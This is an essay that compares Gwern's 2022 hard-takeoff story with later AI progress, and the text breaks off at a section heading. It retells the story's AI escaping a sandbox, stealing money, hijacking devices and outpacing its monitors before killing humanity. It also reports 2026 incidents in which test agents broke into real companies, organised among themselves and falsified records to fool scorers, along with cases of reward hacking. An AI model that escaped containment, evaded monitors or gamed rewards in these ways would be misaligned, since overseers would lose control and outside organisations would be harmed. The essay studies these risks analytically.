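# Gwern's "It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World" (2022) against later developments

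## What happens in the story, and which of its assumptions can be checked?

*It Looks Like You’re Trying To Take Over The World* (2022) is a short story by Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer who publishes at gwern.net. In the story, a neural network escapes from a routine overnight experiment at a technology company and wipes out humanity within about a month. It depicts what people in AI safety call a hard takeoff, in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it within hours, days or weeks. The title refers both to Clippy, the animated paperclip in old versions of Microsoft Office that popped up offering help with letters, and to a well-known thought experiment about an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which turns the whole world into them.

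Gwern was already known among people who follow AI for *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), an essay on OpenAI's language model GPT-3. A language model is a neural network with a huge set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that training adjusts until the network predicts the next piece of text well. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as its predecessor. Gwern was struck that the larger model could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, though OpenAI had not designed it to. This ability is called meta-learning, or learning how to learn. The scaling hypothesis holds that intelligence needs little beyond simple units and simple learning rules, provided they get enough parameters, data and computation.

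The plot depends on another idea from the essay. Gwern describes a large network as a set of competing sub-models. One that memorises sums learns quickly and does well early on, but it cannot memorise every sum on the internet. With enough data, a sub-model that actually does arithmetic replaces it, perhaps abruptly. In the story, the network goes through a similar switch and acquires a concept of itself.

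Gwern first wrote the story as a reply in a discussion thread, then posted it on LessWrong, a forum with a long history of debate about AI risk. GreaterWrong, an alternative front end to the forum, dates that post to 9 March 2022. In the LessWrong post of *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World*, Gwern invites readers to imagine a hard takeoff "using only known sorts of NN [neural network] & scaling effects". The version on Gwern's own site adds that the story may help to "defamiliarize the 2022 state of machine learning". Gwern explained in the comments that everything should look like made-up technobabble on a first reading, and that on a second, with links to the research papers visible, the reader should keep finding that the things described exist. The site's newsletter, *March 2022 News* (2022), lists the story together with a new "reader-mode" that hides links and most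 other page elements on a first reading.

### The plot by its own clock

The section headings count time from the start of a run of a system called HQU. In "1 Second", a researcher at MoogleBook, a fictional company, wearily starts another run because a reviewer has demanded error bars for a paper. HQU uses evolutionary search, which means it generates candidate programs, runs them in a large family of randomised games and favours the ones that earn more reward. Starting from matrix multiplication and gibberish, it reinvents neural networks and gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting weights step by step to reduce error. It then develops continual learning, updating its weights while it works and keeping the changes.

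The run is small enough to stay below the legal limit. Since an accident with a system called FluttershAI, rules known as the Taipei Entente have required a month's notice and an ethics board's approval for any run above 50,000 petaflop-days. A petaflop-day is 10^15 operations a second for one day, or 8.64 × 10^19 operations, so the limit is 4.32 × 10^24 operations. That is about fourteen times the 3,640 petaflop-days that *The Scaling Hypothesis* gives for GPT-3. FluttershAI probably needed more than 75,000 petaflop-days. But the limit applies to each run separately and doesn't count the computation that went into the datasets and earlier models a new run draws on.

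By "1 Minute" the researcher has left for the bars. HQU trains on text prediction, web navigation, programming and games, much of it through reinforcement learning, which rewards it for results. By "1 Hour" it has learned that the general way to solve a problem is to seize control of the environment. At some point it also makes a slightly better choice than usual, and the gains compound. Gwern suggests several possible causes, including a lucky line of code, a deeper network and a hardware fault, but doesn't choose between them.

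In the section headed "1 Day", at 3 a.m., HQU "groks" a set of tasks. Researchers use the word when a network suddenly generalises long after it has fitted its training data perfectly. The logs show a small bump, but nobody is looking at them. HQU now understands that it is an agent in a world, and that its reward is a piece of software running on a computer. Researchers had expected that insight only from models at least a hundred times bigger than the biggest in existence.

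HQU then reads an old web page about an evil AI called Clippy, which behaves well until it is strong enough to misbehave. A network trained to predict text is good at playing parts, and HQU notices that Clippy's circumstances match its own. It assigns a 0.001% probability to being Clippy. Later, playing Clippy through to the end, it realises that an AI in control of its own computers could set its reward as high as it liked. HQU knows that people would call this reward hacking, earning the reward without doing the task as intended, but does not care. Even when multiplied by a tiny probability, a reward that large far exceeds what HQU could earn from any honest task. So HQU starts to favour what Clippy would do, and treats each shift in that direction as further evidence that it is Clippy. The probability reaches 0.1%, and its log odds rise by one unit an hour. If the logarithm is the natural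 one, the probability will reach 50% in about seven hours.

HQU can act immediately because MoogleBook allows it live internet access. It runs in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be cut off from outside systems, but agents need real websites to practise on. HQU breaks into one of these sites through a badly written form, using SQL injection, an old technique for inserting database commands into a form field. After seeing itself do this, it no longer doubts who it is, and the story starts calling it Clippy. Clippy copies its weights, some 50 terabytes, to the hacked machine. The transfer sets off no alarms because 50 terabytes is a small amount of data for MoogleBook.

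Clippy now makes what Gwern calls its biggest mistake by assuming that whoever trained it was watching carefully. Lying low for years would give it the best odds of success if nobody has noticed its escape, but a single copy is easy to shut down if somebody has. Clippy can't be certain, so it chooses to move fast. The pace of later events is therefore partly Clippy's choice, and a more patient Clippy could have attempted a slow takeover.

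"1 Week" runs from one Friday to the next. On the first Friday, Clippy finds a flaw in a new cryptocurrency that relies on zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The flaw lets it create coins undetected. On Saturday it cashes out and rents cloud computers, using synthetic faces on video calls with sales staff. By Sunday it is spending $50 million an hour, ten times the cost of training GPT-3 according to *The Scaling Hypothesis*.

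The rented machines are too poorly connected to train a new model from scratch, but they are well suited to search, which means trying many lines of action and keeping the best. Gwern's rule of thumb is that ten times the computation adds about 200 Elo points, the rating unit of chess, which raises an even chance of winning to roughly 75%. Clippy now has more than a hundred times its earlier computation, which by the same formula raises the chance to about 91%. It uses this advantage to find a security flaw in Linux, the operating system behind much of the internet, and picks out a billion devices powerful enough to be worth hijacking. Its computing power is now more than 10,000 times what it started with.

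On Monday the copies, called the Clippæ, discredit security researchers, stir up political hatreds and impersonate presidents. They run simulations at about real time on a billion machines, which gives them nearly 32 years of experience every second. Only LevAIthan, an AI in the US national laboratories, detects what is happening. Its builders have split it into many sub-models, each below human level, which communicate in readable language that humans audit. This design makes it safe but far too slow. When it tells its overseers to press the red button, they lack the authority to do so and start a second run to rule out a false alarm. Meanwhile, hijacked drones destroy LevAIthan.

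On Tuesday the Clippæ take over a secret supercomputer and begin training a much larger successor, using their own improved training method, which cuts decades of work to days. On Wednesday engineers work out what the botnet is. On Thursday much of the internet shuts down, but it is too late, and the successor, Clippy2, comes online. It equals the best humans at almost everything and beats them at most things, whereas the first Clippy was a gifted hacker with large gaps in its abilities. Gwern's closing tally for the week puts the Clippæ's computation at about 100,000 times HQU's, or 1,000 times that of the largest run humans had made.

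The killing happens between that Friday and the section headed "1 Month". Nanomachines, nuclear war and synthesised plagues all play a part, though Gwern complained in a comment under the LessWrong post that readers kept overlooking the last two. Clippy2 then worries about rivals in other star systems and launches the remaining missiles. The headings "1 Year", "1 Decade" and "1 Century" have no text under them.

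### Claims, assumptions and props

Some of this was already established in 2022. The story links to evidence that performance improves predictably with scale, that networks sometimes generalise abruptly, and that evolutionary search can rediscover basic learning algorithms. These links show that each effect had been reported, but not that the effects would combine into an HQU, and LessWrong readers pressed Gwern on that point.

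Other details only serve the plot. An equally capable Clippy could have succeeded without the nanomachines, the eccentric billionaire's supercomputer or the drone strike, using other means. The story doesn't depend on machine consciousness either. Late in the story, the narrator insists at length that Clippy2 only "fake-plans" and "fake-learns". When a reader asked whether this was sincere, Gwern replied that it mocked people who say such things, and that if a system can run a fleet of drones without inner experience, inner experience makes no difference to safety.

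Between the two lie assumptions about the near future, and these are what later events can bear on.

1. Training method and scaling. A single network, trained on text prediction and on rewarded tasks together, becomes a capable general agent, and more computation keeps making it better. An evolutionary search designs the network with almost no human help.
2. Meta-learning and continual learning. The system learns how to learn, and its weights go on changing as it works, so that an idea from one episode survives into the next.
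3. Speed. A decisive gain can arrive within one modest run, without showing in the logs, and a further thousandfold increase in scale takes about a week.
4. Laboratory practice. A leading company lets an agent with hacking skills run overnight on the live internet with nobody watching, under a rule that counts only the size of the run. Where overseers are careful, as with LevAIthan, the care costs them the race.
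5. Motive. The AI turns on people because it has read stories about AIs that do, takes itself for one of them, and calculates that the reward is worth it.
6. Money and computing power. An escaped AI can steal hundreds of millions of dollars, rent or hijack enough hardware, and train a better model across slow internet connections before anyone stops it.

The plot depends on the second assumption more than it first appears to. A system that discarded its weights after each episode would also lose the 0.001% suspicion it had formed. In the story, continual learning preserves the suspicion, and the narrator remarks that the "old-fashioned 2020s era research paradigm" could not do this. The story therefore relies on at least one advance that did not exist in 2022. *Clippy²*, a reader's summary, goes too far in claiming that the story assumes no new software and no more supercomputing power than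 was already available.

The story also relies on future hardware. Gwern sets it in "A.D. 20XX" and runs HQU on a pod of "TPUv10" chips; in March 2022 Google's TPUs, its in-house AI processors, were in their fourth generation. Anything in the story that has already happened counts in its favour, but if something has not happened, either the story is wrong or it may be too early to tell. Gwern gives no specific date or probabilities, so it is often impossible to know which.

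Gwern has kept revising the story, so any check depends on which version is used. Early commenters call the AI HXU, apparently its name in an earlier version. The opening paragraph on LessWrong mentions old runs with "anomalously high performance values", while the gwern.net version says "anomalously high gain of function", a phrase borrowed from risky virus research. A joke about Twitter as "the service formerly known as X" cannot be older than July 2023, when the company changed its name. One commenter observed that a link about the game-playing system MuZero first led to the original paper and later to Gwern's own collection of papers on it.

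None of these changes affects the plot, and the comments under the LessWrong post preserve much of the older wording. Readers there quote, almost exactly as they now stand, the passages in which the AI compares itself with Clippy and weighs the astronomical reward. They also argue over the cryptocurrency flaw and the hijacked internet, so all of these parts can safely be treated as early. The dating of exact figures is less certain. If the Taipei limit of 50,000 petaflop-days matched a later law, it would be a striking guess only if it also appeared in a copy of the story older than that law. One commenter mentioned that the Internet Archive holds several copies.

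## Have AI systems been built, and have they improved, in the way the story assumed?

### HQU's design

HQU starts almost from scratch. Gwern describes it as a descendant of AutoML-Zero, a 2020 Google project in which Esteban Real and colleagues used evolutionary search to assemble learning programs from basic mathematical operations. On small image-recognition tasks, the search rediscovered a two-layer neural network trained by gradient descent. HQU applies the same principle to the primitive operations of a graphics chip to produce raw binary programs. Gwern admits that evolution is a very stupid way to search, but argues that neural networks are easy to find, since about 1,000 bits can describe a good image classifier.

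HQU acquires continual learning in steps. At first, a network updates its weights only after an episode, such as one game, ends. Once it can update them during the episode, HQU copies the final weights into the next one. Real networks that train on new material like this tend to lose what they learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Gwern stipulates that large networks in 20XX have overcome this. HQU then learns how to learn, and later how to explore an unfamiliar problem.

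In the comments on *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World*, a reader called nostalgebraist, who knew many of the linked papers, tried to work out one design that would fit the story's whole description of HQU and could not. The difficulty is that the story nests programs inside machinery that outputs them. HQU compares its own history with Clippy's, so a single program must have played through many games and remembered them. But then that program is doing all the learning, and the machinery that outputs programs has no obvious purpose. If evolution does the learning instead, each program runs for only one trial, and its model of the world is lost at the end. Evolution also needs a vast number of trials. If the computers of 20XX can run that many trials of something as clever as HQU, nostalgebraist asked, why haven't slightly simpler systems already taken over the world?

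The story also differs from real research in smaller ways. HQU finishes overnight because its "critical batch size" is huge. This is the number of examples beyond which averaging over more of them hardly improves an update. The concept comes from gradient descent, and nostalgebraist could not fit it to evolutionary methods. Researchers in 2022 were also trying to make everything trainable by gradient descent, so a return to evolutionary methods was an odd way to extrapolate their work.

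Gwern argued at length with other critics in the thread, but the discussion under nostalgebraist's comment drifted to a side issue, whether DeepMind's game-playing system MuZero learns to search inside its own network. The current text of the story does settle one point, because it has the weights copied forward, which preserves the picture of the world. A charitable reader could also suppose that evolution finds a good learning rule early on and that a single network then trains by it, in which case batch size would make sense. But the search for the rule, the part of the project that needs the most computation, would then have to fit into the first hours of a cheap overnight job. The evolutionary opening would also become dispensable. Nostalgebraist also suspected this, and asked whether anything from "1 Day" onwards would fail to happen with a merely gigantic GPT or MuZero.

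### The route developers took

Developers built the gigantic GPT. They train a language model on an enormous amount of text, then use reinforcement learning on human preferences to make it follow instructions. OpenAI had published that second step, as InstructGPT, weeks before the story appeared. More recently, developers have added reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code. That produced the "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before answering. *Trends in AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, dates the first of them, OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, to September 2024. The ingredients had not changed much by 2026, when OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* credited pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment work.

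So Gwern has been wrong about the method so far, but was much closer on the mix of training tasks and the reason for it, which is that HQU's owners want agents. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described a supply chain of companies building practice environments, in which models learn to navigate a web browser or build financial models in Excel. As in the story, one network became good at very different things. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 100% on ExploitBench, a hacking test. Nostalgebraist's suspicion was right about skills, since hacking at HQU's level did not require an exotic hybrid.

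Scaling also continued to work, though researchers corrected the method in March 2022, the month the story came out. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on roughly four times as much data as the company's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion. Chinchilla performed better with about the same amount of computation. Developers had been making their models too big and training them on too little data. The Clippæ in the story make a loosely similar discovery, that human scaling recipes fall short of what is theoretically possible, but their improvement cuts decades of training to days, and Chinchilla's was far smaller.

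Since the story was published in 2022, larger training runs have not always produced more successful models. According to the review *AI in 2025*, GPT-4.5 and Grok 4, two of that year's largest models, lost out to models with apparently smaller pretraining runs and better post-training. The review attributes this more to the cost and hardware demands of serving giant models than to any breakdown in the scaling laws.

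The assumption about meta-learning has held up best. GPT-3 already had the ability in 2020. In January 2023 DeepMind's AdA, an agent trained on a vast range of tasks in a simulated 3D world, adapted to new ones within a few attempts, about as quickly as people do. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games without instructions. But AdA and GPT-3 adapt without changing their weights. They keep what they learn in temporary memory, which is lost when the episode or prompt ends.

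### Learned learning rules and continual learning

Steven Byrnes's post *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* argues against expecting AI to arrive through a search that designs the learning algorithm. Byrnes distinguishes this kind of search, which works out the fundamental design of the inner algorithm and leaves people to make sense of the result, from the many searches that only adjust a few settings in an algorithm people wrote. Many apparent examples of the first kind are weaker than they look. An evolutionary search from 2021 rediscovered temporal-difference learning, a standard rule in reinforcement learning, but its designers had deliberately chosen a search language that could express existing algorithms.

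DiscoRL, which Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at DeepMind published in *Nature* in October 2025, comes closer to HQU. A population of agents played many games while an outer process adjusted the rule by which they learned. The resulting rule beat human-designed rules on a standard set of Atari games and also worked on games it had not been trained on. This is evidence that a machine can find a better learning rule than researchers have. DiscoRL is still far from HQU because people supplied the neural networks, the outer process used gradients instead of evolution, and the product was an update rule for researchers to use.

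AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses evolution, as HQU does in the story. Its language models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the best ones become the starting point for more changes. HQU starts with blind evolution and acquires language later, whereas AlphaEvolve starts with language models. This is probably why it works, because a model trained on a great deal of code proposes far better changes than random mutation does. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method. It also let AI improve the training of AI by speeding up a component of the training of Google's own Gemini models, but this cut their training time by only 1%.

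Continual learning has lagged. A forecaster had predicted that within six months a small model would match GPT-4 while constantly updating its weights, and the compiler of *2025 in AI predictions* judged the forecast false. Patel argued at the end of 2025 that the laboratories' own behaviour suggested models would not soon learn on the job, since there would otherwise be little point in training them to use Excel beforehand. Google Research was by then working on the problem with Nested Learning, which treats a model as a set of optimisation problems nested inside one another. According to the announcement, as quoted by imtringued on the forum Hacker News, it aims to reduce catastrophic forgetting or avoid it altogether.

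Agents can write notes to a file and read them back in a later session, a partial substitute for weight updates that Gwern did not use. An idea can then last beyond the episode it came from even if the weights don't change. HQU's suspicion that it was Clippy could survive this way, but it would be in a text file that a person could open.

### How much computation

Gwern's Taipei limit of 4.32 × 10^24 operations matches no later law, so it matters little when he wrote it. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training exceeds 10^25 operations. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10^26.

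Both laws also require less of developers than the Taipei Entente does. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the EU threshold, and California requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, but neither law makes anyone wait for an ethics board. However, both count more computation toward their thresholds. The Taipei limit applies to each run separately, whereas both laws add later fine-tuning to the original training, and the EU also includes computation used to generate synthetic data. This closes part of the loophole that exempts HQU, though a run of HQU's size would fall under both thresholds anyway.

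Real training runs soon exceeded the story's limit. GPT-4, released a year after the story, was the first model above 10^25 operations in Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, and a later count included more than 30 others at that scale. Estimates for the same model can differ. *AI in 2025* puts Grok 4 at about 3 × 10^26 operations, while Epoch AI puts it at about 5 × 10^26. Info Data's *Quanta matematica serve per addestrare un’intelligenza artificiale?* (2026) uses Epoch AI's estimates and puts GPT-6 Astra at almost 10^27. That is over 50 million times the computation used to train GPT-1 in 2018.

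| Run or threshold | Operations | Multiple of the story's limit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3.1 × 10^23 | 0.07 |
| Taipei Entente (fictional) | 4.32 × 10^24 | 1 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | 2.3 |
| Llama 3 405B (2024) | 4 × 10^25 | 9 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | 23 |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 3 to 5 × 10^26 | 69 to 116 |
| GPT-4.5 (2025) | 4 × 10^26 | 93 |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | almost 10^27 | about 230 |

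In Gwern's story, HQU stays below the limit and is perhaps a hundredth the size of LevAIthan, the government's system, so LevAIthan took at most 4.3 × 10^26 operations. GPT-6 Astra took more than twice that many.

The underestimate comes from the story's growth rate. In the story, the largest runs have historically doubled in size every 18 months, because they use a constant share of computing power, which grows with Moore's law. At that pace, starting from GPT-3 in May 2020, the largest runs would not have reached the Taipei limit until about January 2026. Epoch AI has measured fivefold growth a year since 2020, or a doubling every 5.2 months. The 90% interval for annual growth is fourfold to sixfold.

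Gwern was roughly right about the hardware. Epoch AI finds that the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has grown 49% a year since 2023, doubling every 1.7 years. But the story left out the growth in spending. Training costs have multiplied by about 3.5 each year. Together, the two trends imply that training compute grows by a factor of about 5.2 a year (3.5 × 1.49), close to the whole measured trend. The largest training runs have also used a growing share of the world's AI computing capacity, since Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that total capacity has grown by a factor of only about 3.3 a year since 2022.

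This makes the Clippæ's week somewhat less outlandish. A thousandfold increase over the largest previous run is ten doublings, which would take 15 years at Gwern's pace and a little over four at the measured pace. Fitting four years of progress into a week is still an extraordinary assumption, and whether an escaped model could get hold of the machines is a separate question.

### Leaps overnight

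A data centre could easily complete a run at the story's limit of 4.32 × 10^24 operations overnight. The largest one known to Epoch AI has the capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, each capable of about 10^15 operations a second. At 40% of that peak, the run would take two hours if it could use the entire site.

In the story, HQU is a modest rerun for a paper. Frontier models take much longer to train, because developers make the runs bigger instead of finishing them sooner. Epoch AI found that training time has grown about 1.4 times a year since 2020 and would reach nine months by around 2027. Runs longer than that would stop making economic sense. The games writer ずんこ。 (2026) reported in *AI「GPT-6 Astra」は10万基以上のNVIDIA製GPUでトレーニングされていた* that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips.

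Grokking, the effect Gwern uses to explain the leap, is real. Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI described it in January 2022. They trained small networks on arithmetic puzzles, such as division where the numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. A network memorised its training examples quickly but did no better than chance on new ones. After hundreds of times more training, it also began to get the new ones right.

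However, the grokking experiments trained networks on tiny datasets many times over, while a large language model sees most of its text only once or a few times. Nostalgebraist pointed out that the plot needs only some sudden gain in ability, which doesn't have to come from grokking. Neel Nanda and colleagues later analysed a small network that had grokked modular addition, in which totals wrap around as on a clock. The change was less sudden than it looked, because the network had been building a general method for some time while its test scores stayed flat. The scores jumped once it shed the memorised answers.

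Researchers had a similar argument about large models. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues collected examples of "emergent abilities", tasks on which small language models scored near chance and larger ones suddenly did well. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the tasks. Suppose a ten-digit answer counts as correct only if every digit is right. A model that gets each digit right 70% of the time scores about 3%, one at 90% scores 35%, and one at 97% scores 74%, so smooth improvement in the underlying skill produces a sharp rise in the score.

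Gwern's worry could still be right, because some tasks are all or nothing. Software that completes only nine steps of a ten-step break-in fails to break in, so smooth improvement can still produce an abrupt change in what a model can do to the world. But the emergence debate is about differences between finished models of different sizes, whereas HQU's leap happens overnight inside one small model. Evidence about jumps between models is only indirect evidence about a jump like HQU's.

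AI models have improved quickly and, on the broadest measures, fairly steadily. In March 2025, Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR, a group that tests AI agents, reported that the length of task the best models could complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They measured length by how long a task takes a skilled person. The top score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 a year for models without reasoning. This acceleration coincided with a change in training method. Progress may be accelerating again, since Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, scored 174 on the index. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, place that score above the trend that held for reasoning models before GPT-6 Astra.

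These gains came over months, from one release to the next. No publicly known training run has produced a leap like HQU's within hours.

The measures score finished models, so they would probably miss a leap that happened during a training run. They can also miss what matters in a finished model. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern complained that GPT-3's results on the standard language benchmarks did not show how inventive its writing would be. The small bump in HQU's logs is plausible for the same reason, because an average over thousands of tasks hides a change in a few of them. Nanda and colleagues could see their network's general method forming before the test scores improved, but only because they had worked out what to look for inside a very small model. HQU's owners can't do this in Gwern's story, because the usual tools for reading a network return concepts that look sensible but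 leave much of its activity unexplained.

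## Do laboratories watch their models as loosely as in the story, and do models turn for the same reason?

Somebody at MoogleBook could have caught HQU by watching what it did, without understanding its network. But no alarm goes off and nobody reads the logs, even though the run has live internet access. The researcher has also kept the run under the reporting limit because, with a month's notice, "they'd never make the rebuttal" to the journal's reviewers, according to a passage quoted in *Clippy²*.

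In 2022, the story's loose monitoring could pass for satire. In the summer of 2026, several laboratories disclosed that their models had broken into real companies' computers during tests, and published detailed accounts of how closely the models had been monitored.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can attack a program through a specified flaw. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, models that operate a computer by themselves, in sandboxes that were supposed to have no internet access. Between 11 and 13 July some of the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

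Hugging Face noticed first, and announced a security incident on 16 July. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, OpenAI began investigating after an alert about odd activity on its internal systems. On 20 July, nine days after the break-in began, it found evidence that the intruders were its own agents.

There had been warnings since May. An agent in a training run, stuck on a task that needed a file it couldn't reach, left a note on an internal service asking other agents to upload it. Others found such notes and added their own, and the notes grew into a message board. By 26 May agents had reached the internet, and around then an internal team saw both the message board and the forbidden access. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Staff on call traced it to an ExploitGym run and advised that the run could continue. A week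 later the agents' traffic crashed the internal service. Investigators discovered that agents had gained administrator rights over it, and took it offline. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, count several missed chances in these events.

So the alarms did go off, and people looked at them and let the run continue. Gwern's story has a similar scene at the careful laboratory, where LevAIthan's overseers respond to its warning by starting a second run. Under OpenAI's new rule, staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. The company also now monitors the reasoning that models write out as they work, which it says would have paged the security team more than a day before the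 break-in.

The agents' written reasoning was extremely frank. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI going through it. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), counts about 1,200 agents on the message board, more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents in the attack. Many wrote that the attack was outside their task and continued anyway. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), only a handful considered telling a human, and none did. Don't Worry About the Vase's *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026) remarks that LessWrong would have dismissed the same events as "too on the nose" if they had been posted as a story.

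Reading such logs takes more work than the story suggests. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). They used roughly $400,000 worth of AI analysis to get through them, and warn that the AI made mistakes and that they probably didn't catch all of them.

### Anthropic's four cases

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents found in a review of 141,006 test runs. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, the company found a fourth case in a batch that its search had missed. That case dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. An automatic filter passed 9.2 million of them to Claude for review,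 and Claude found no other case as serious as those four.

Each of the seven runs involved between about 10 and 34 hours of active work, so HQU's unattended night is realistic. The January case went undiscovered for about seven months. Anthropic could reach two of the three affected organisations in the July report, and neither had detected anything. The company acknowledged that watching the logs in real time would have helped expose the problem sooner.

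MoogleBook gives its agents live internet access as a matter of policy. In Anthropic's case, Claude's instructions said it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in an outside partner's test environment had accidentally left the connection open. OpenAI's agents had to break out to get access. In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, as MoogleBook does with its agents, and the model took unauthorised actions online.

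The models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised a real company, assumed it was part of the exercise and carried on, reaching a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, while repeatedly writing that it was in a simulation. An unreleased research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real. But when Anthropic reran that model from points in the same transcript, it usually kept attacking, so it may have stopped by chance.

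In July Anthropic said these cases were closer to operational failures than alignment failures. After closer study, it concluded that the models had also been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue. They were still very unlike Clippy. By Anthropic's account, every model pursued its assigned task, worked alone and hid nothing, and according to the July report, none tried to copy itself out. OpenAI's agents were more like the Clippæ because they organised themselves and tampered with evidence. Wijk and colleagues found falsified command records in about 7% of the transcripts they examined, mostly small tests of a method for fooling the automatic scorer.

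Meta and Google also confirmed break-ins by their models, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

### Haste without a reporting limit

None of these accounts includes a researcher who shrinks a run to avoid paperwork, as the one in the story does. A limit on computation would not have helped anyway, because the danger came from what the models could reach during a test. Examples of the hurry that led to the researcher's choice are easier to find.

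Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) admits that its cyber tests had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It also says that by spring the company was producing practice environments for reinforcement learning faster than it could vet them. In April it froze changes to them for about a month, and flagged over 10% of those in use for faults such as broken tasks and rewards that a model could earn by cheating. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed the automatic monitors' warnings as false positives, which kept flawed environments in training for longer.

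That freeze came before the July disclosures and didn't cover tests run by outside partners. Anthropic has since added a monitor that blocks an attempted escape, ends the task and alerts a person. It also asks partners to check before each test that the sandbox is sealed, and to confirm that the task can be solved. But when Anthropic tried some of its new monitors on the old transcripts, those that review a run afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that nothing was real.

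Anthropic did catch one problem much as HQU's owners should have. In February its staff noticed a model in training leaving notes for "the reviewer" on tasks that never mentioned one. They took this as a sign of reward hacking and discarded three days of training. Anthropic would have been more likely than MoogleBook to notice the bump in HQU's logs, at least during a major training run.

### How HQU talks itself into it

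HQU turns because of a belief about what it is and a calculation about reward. It updates the belief by Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds on a hypothesis by how likely the evidence is if the hypothesis is true, divided by how likely it is if the hypothesis is false. With logarithms, the multiplication becomes addition.

A probability of 0.001% means odds of about 1 to 100,000, or −11.5 in natural log odds. A probability of 0.1% is −6.9, and an even chance is zero. At one unit an hour, HQU therefore needs about seven more hours to go from 0.1% to an even chance. To move at that rate, it must be treating each hour of its own behaviour as about 2.7 times as likely to come from a Clippy as from an ordinary HQU. Five hours after the even chance, the probability is above 99%.

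HQU's arithmetic is correct, but its behaviour is poor evidence that it is Clippy. It acts like Clippy because the possible reward is so large, and an ordinary HQU that had done the same calculation would act the same way. The likelihood ratio should therefore be close to one, and HQU should learn almost nothing from watching itself. A text predictor might still drift towards villainy, because it continues whatever character the text so far suggests. The story calls HQU's idea "delusional", so Gwern may have intended the error.

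The reward calculation depends on Clippy's reward being more than 100,000 times what honest work would earn. In the comments on *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World*, a reader called jbash pointed out that common number formats can represent infinity. HQU could set its reward to infinity and would gain nothing from more storage. Another reader, acgt, noticed that any chance of an infinite reward, however small, has infinite expected value, so every plan with such a chance is equally good and HQU might as well do nothing.

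A capped reward causes the opposite problem. Suppose HQU gets 1 for passing a task and 0 for failing, a common arrangement for tasks that a program can check, and passes half of them honestly. A 0.001% chance of a takeover that guarantees a pass has an expected reward of 0.00001, compared with 0.5 for honest work. The gamble is worthwhile only if HQU cares about tasks beyond the present one and a takeover would bring more than 50,000 extra rewarded tasks. In Jbash's reading of the story, HQU has that motive, because an AI that ran the world could keep the rounds going forever.

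### Three objections from readers

Yitz asked why HQU shouldn't identify with a friendly AI instead. If reading about Clippy is enough, people could fill the internet with plausible stories about AIs that turn out well. One reply was that HQU acts only on predicted reward, which is high for Clippy's takeover, whereas a friendly AI's goals are complicated and look nothing like HQU's. Mlogan had a better argument for patience, which was that an AI that behaves well at first can still turn if it later finds out that it is Clippy, but an AI that starts with treachery can't go back. Algon answered that waiting is risky if a rival AI might get there first. Another commenter, iceman, had already started on the friendly stories with a long, mock-serious comment assuring any AI reader that it was far more likely to be CelestAI, a benevolent ruler from *My Little Pony* fan fiction.

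Another reader doubted that training would produce a system that maximises expected reward. On this view, reward strengthens whatever the system has just done, so the system should end up repeating what has worked, and HQU has never earned reward by taking over the world. In a separate comment, a reader worried that web crawlers gathering text for training could reach the story, and asked whether Gwern could block them and have the Internet Archive's copies removed.

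### Reward-seeking in practice

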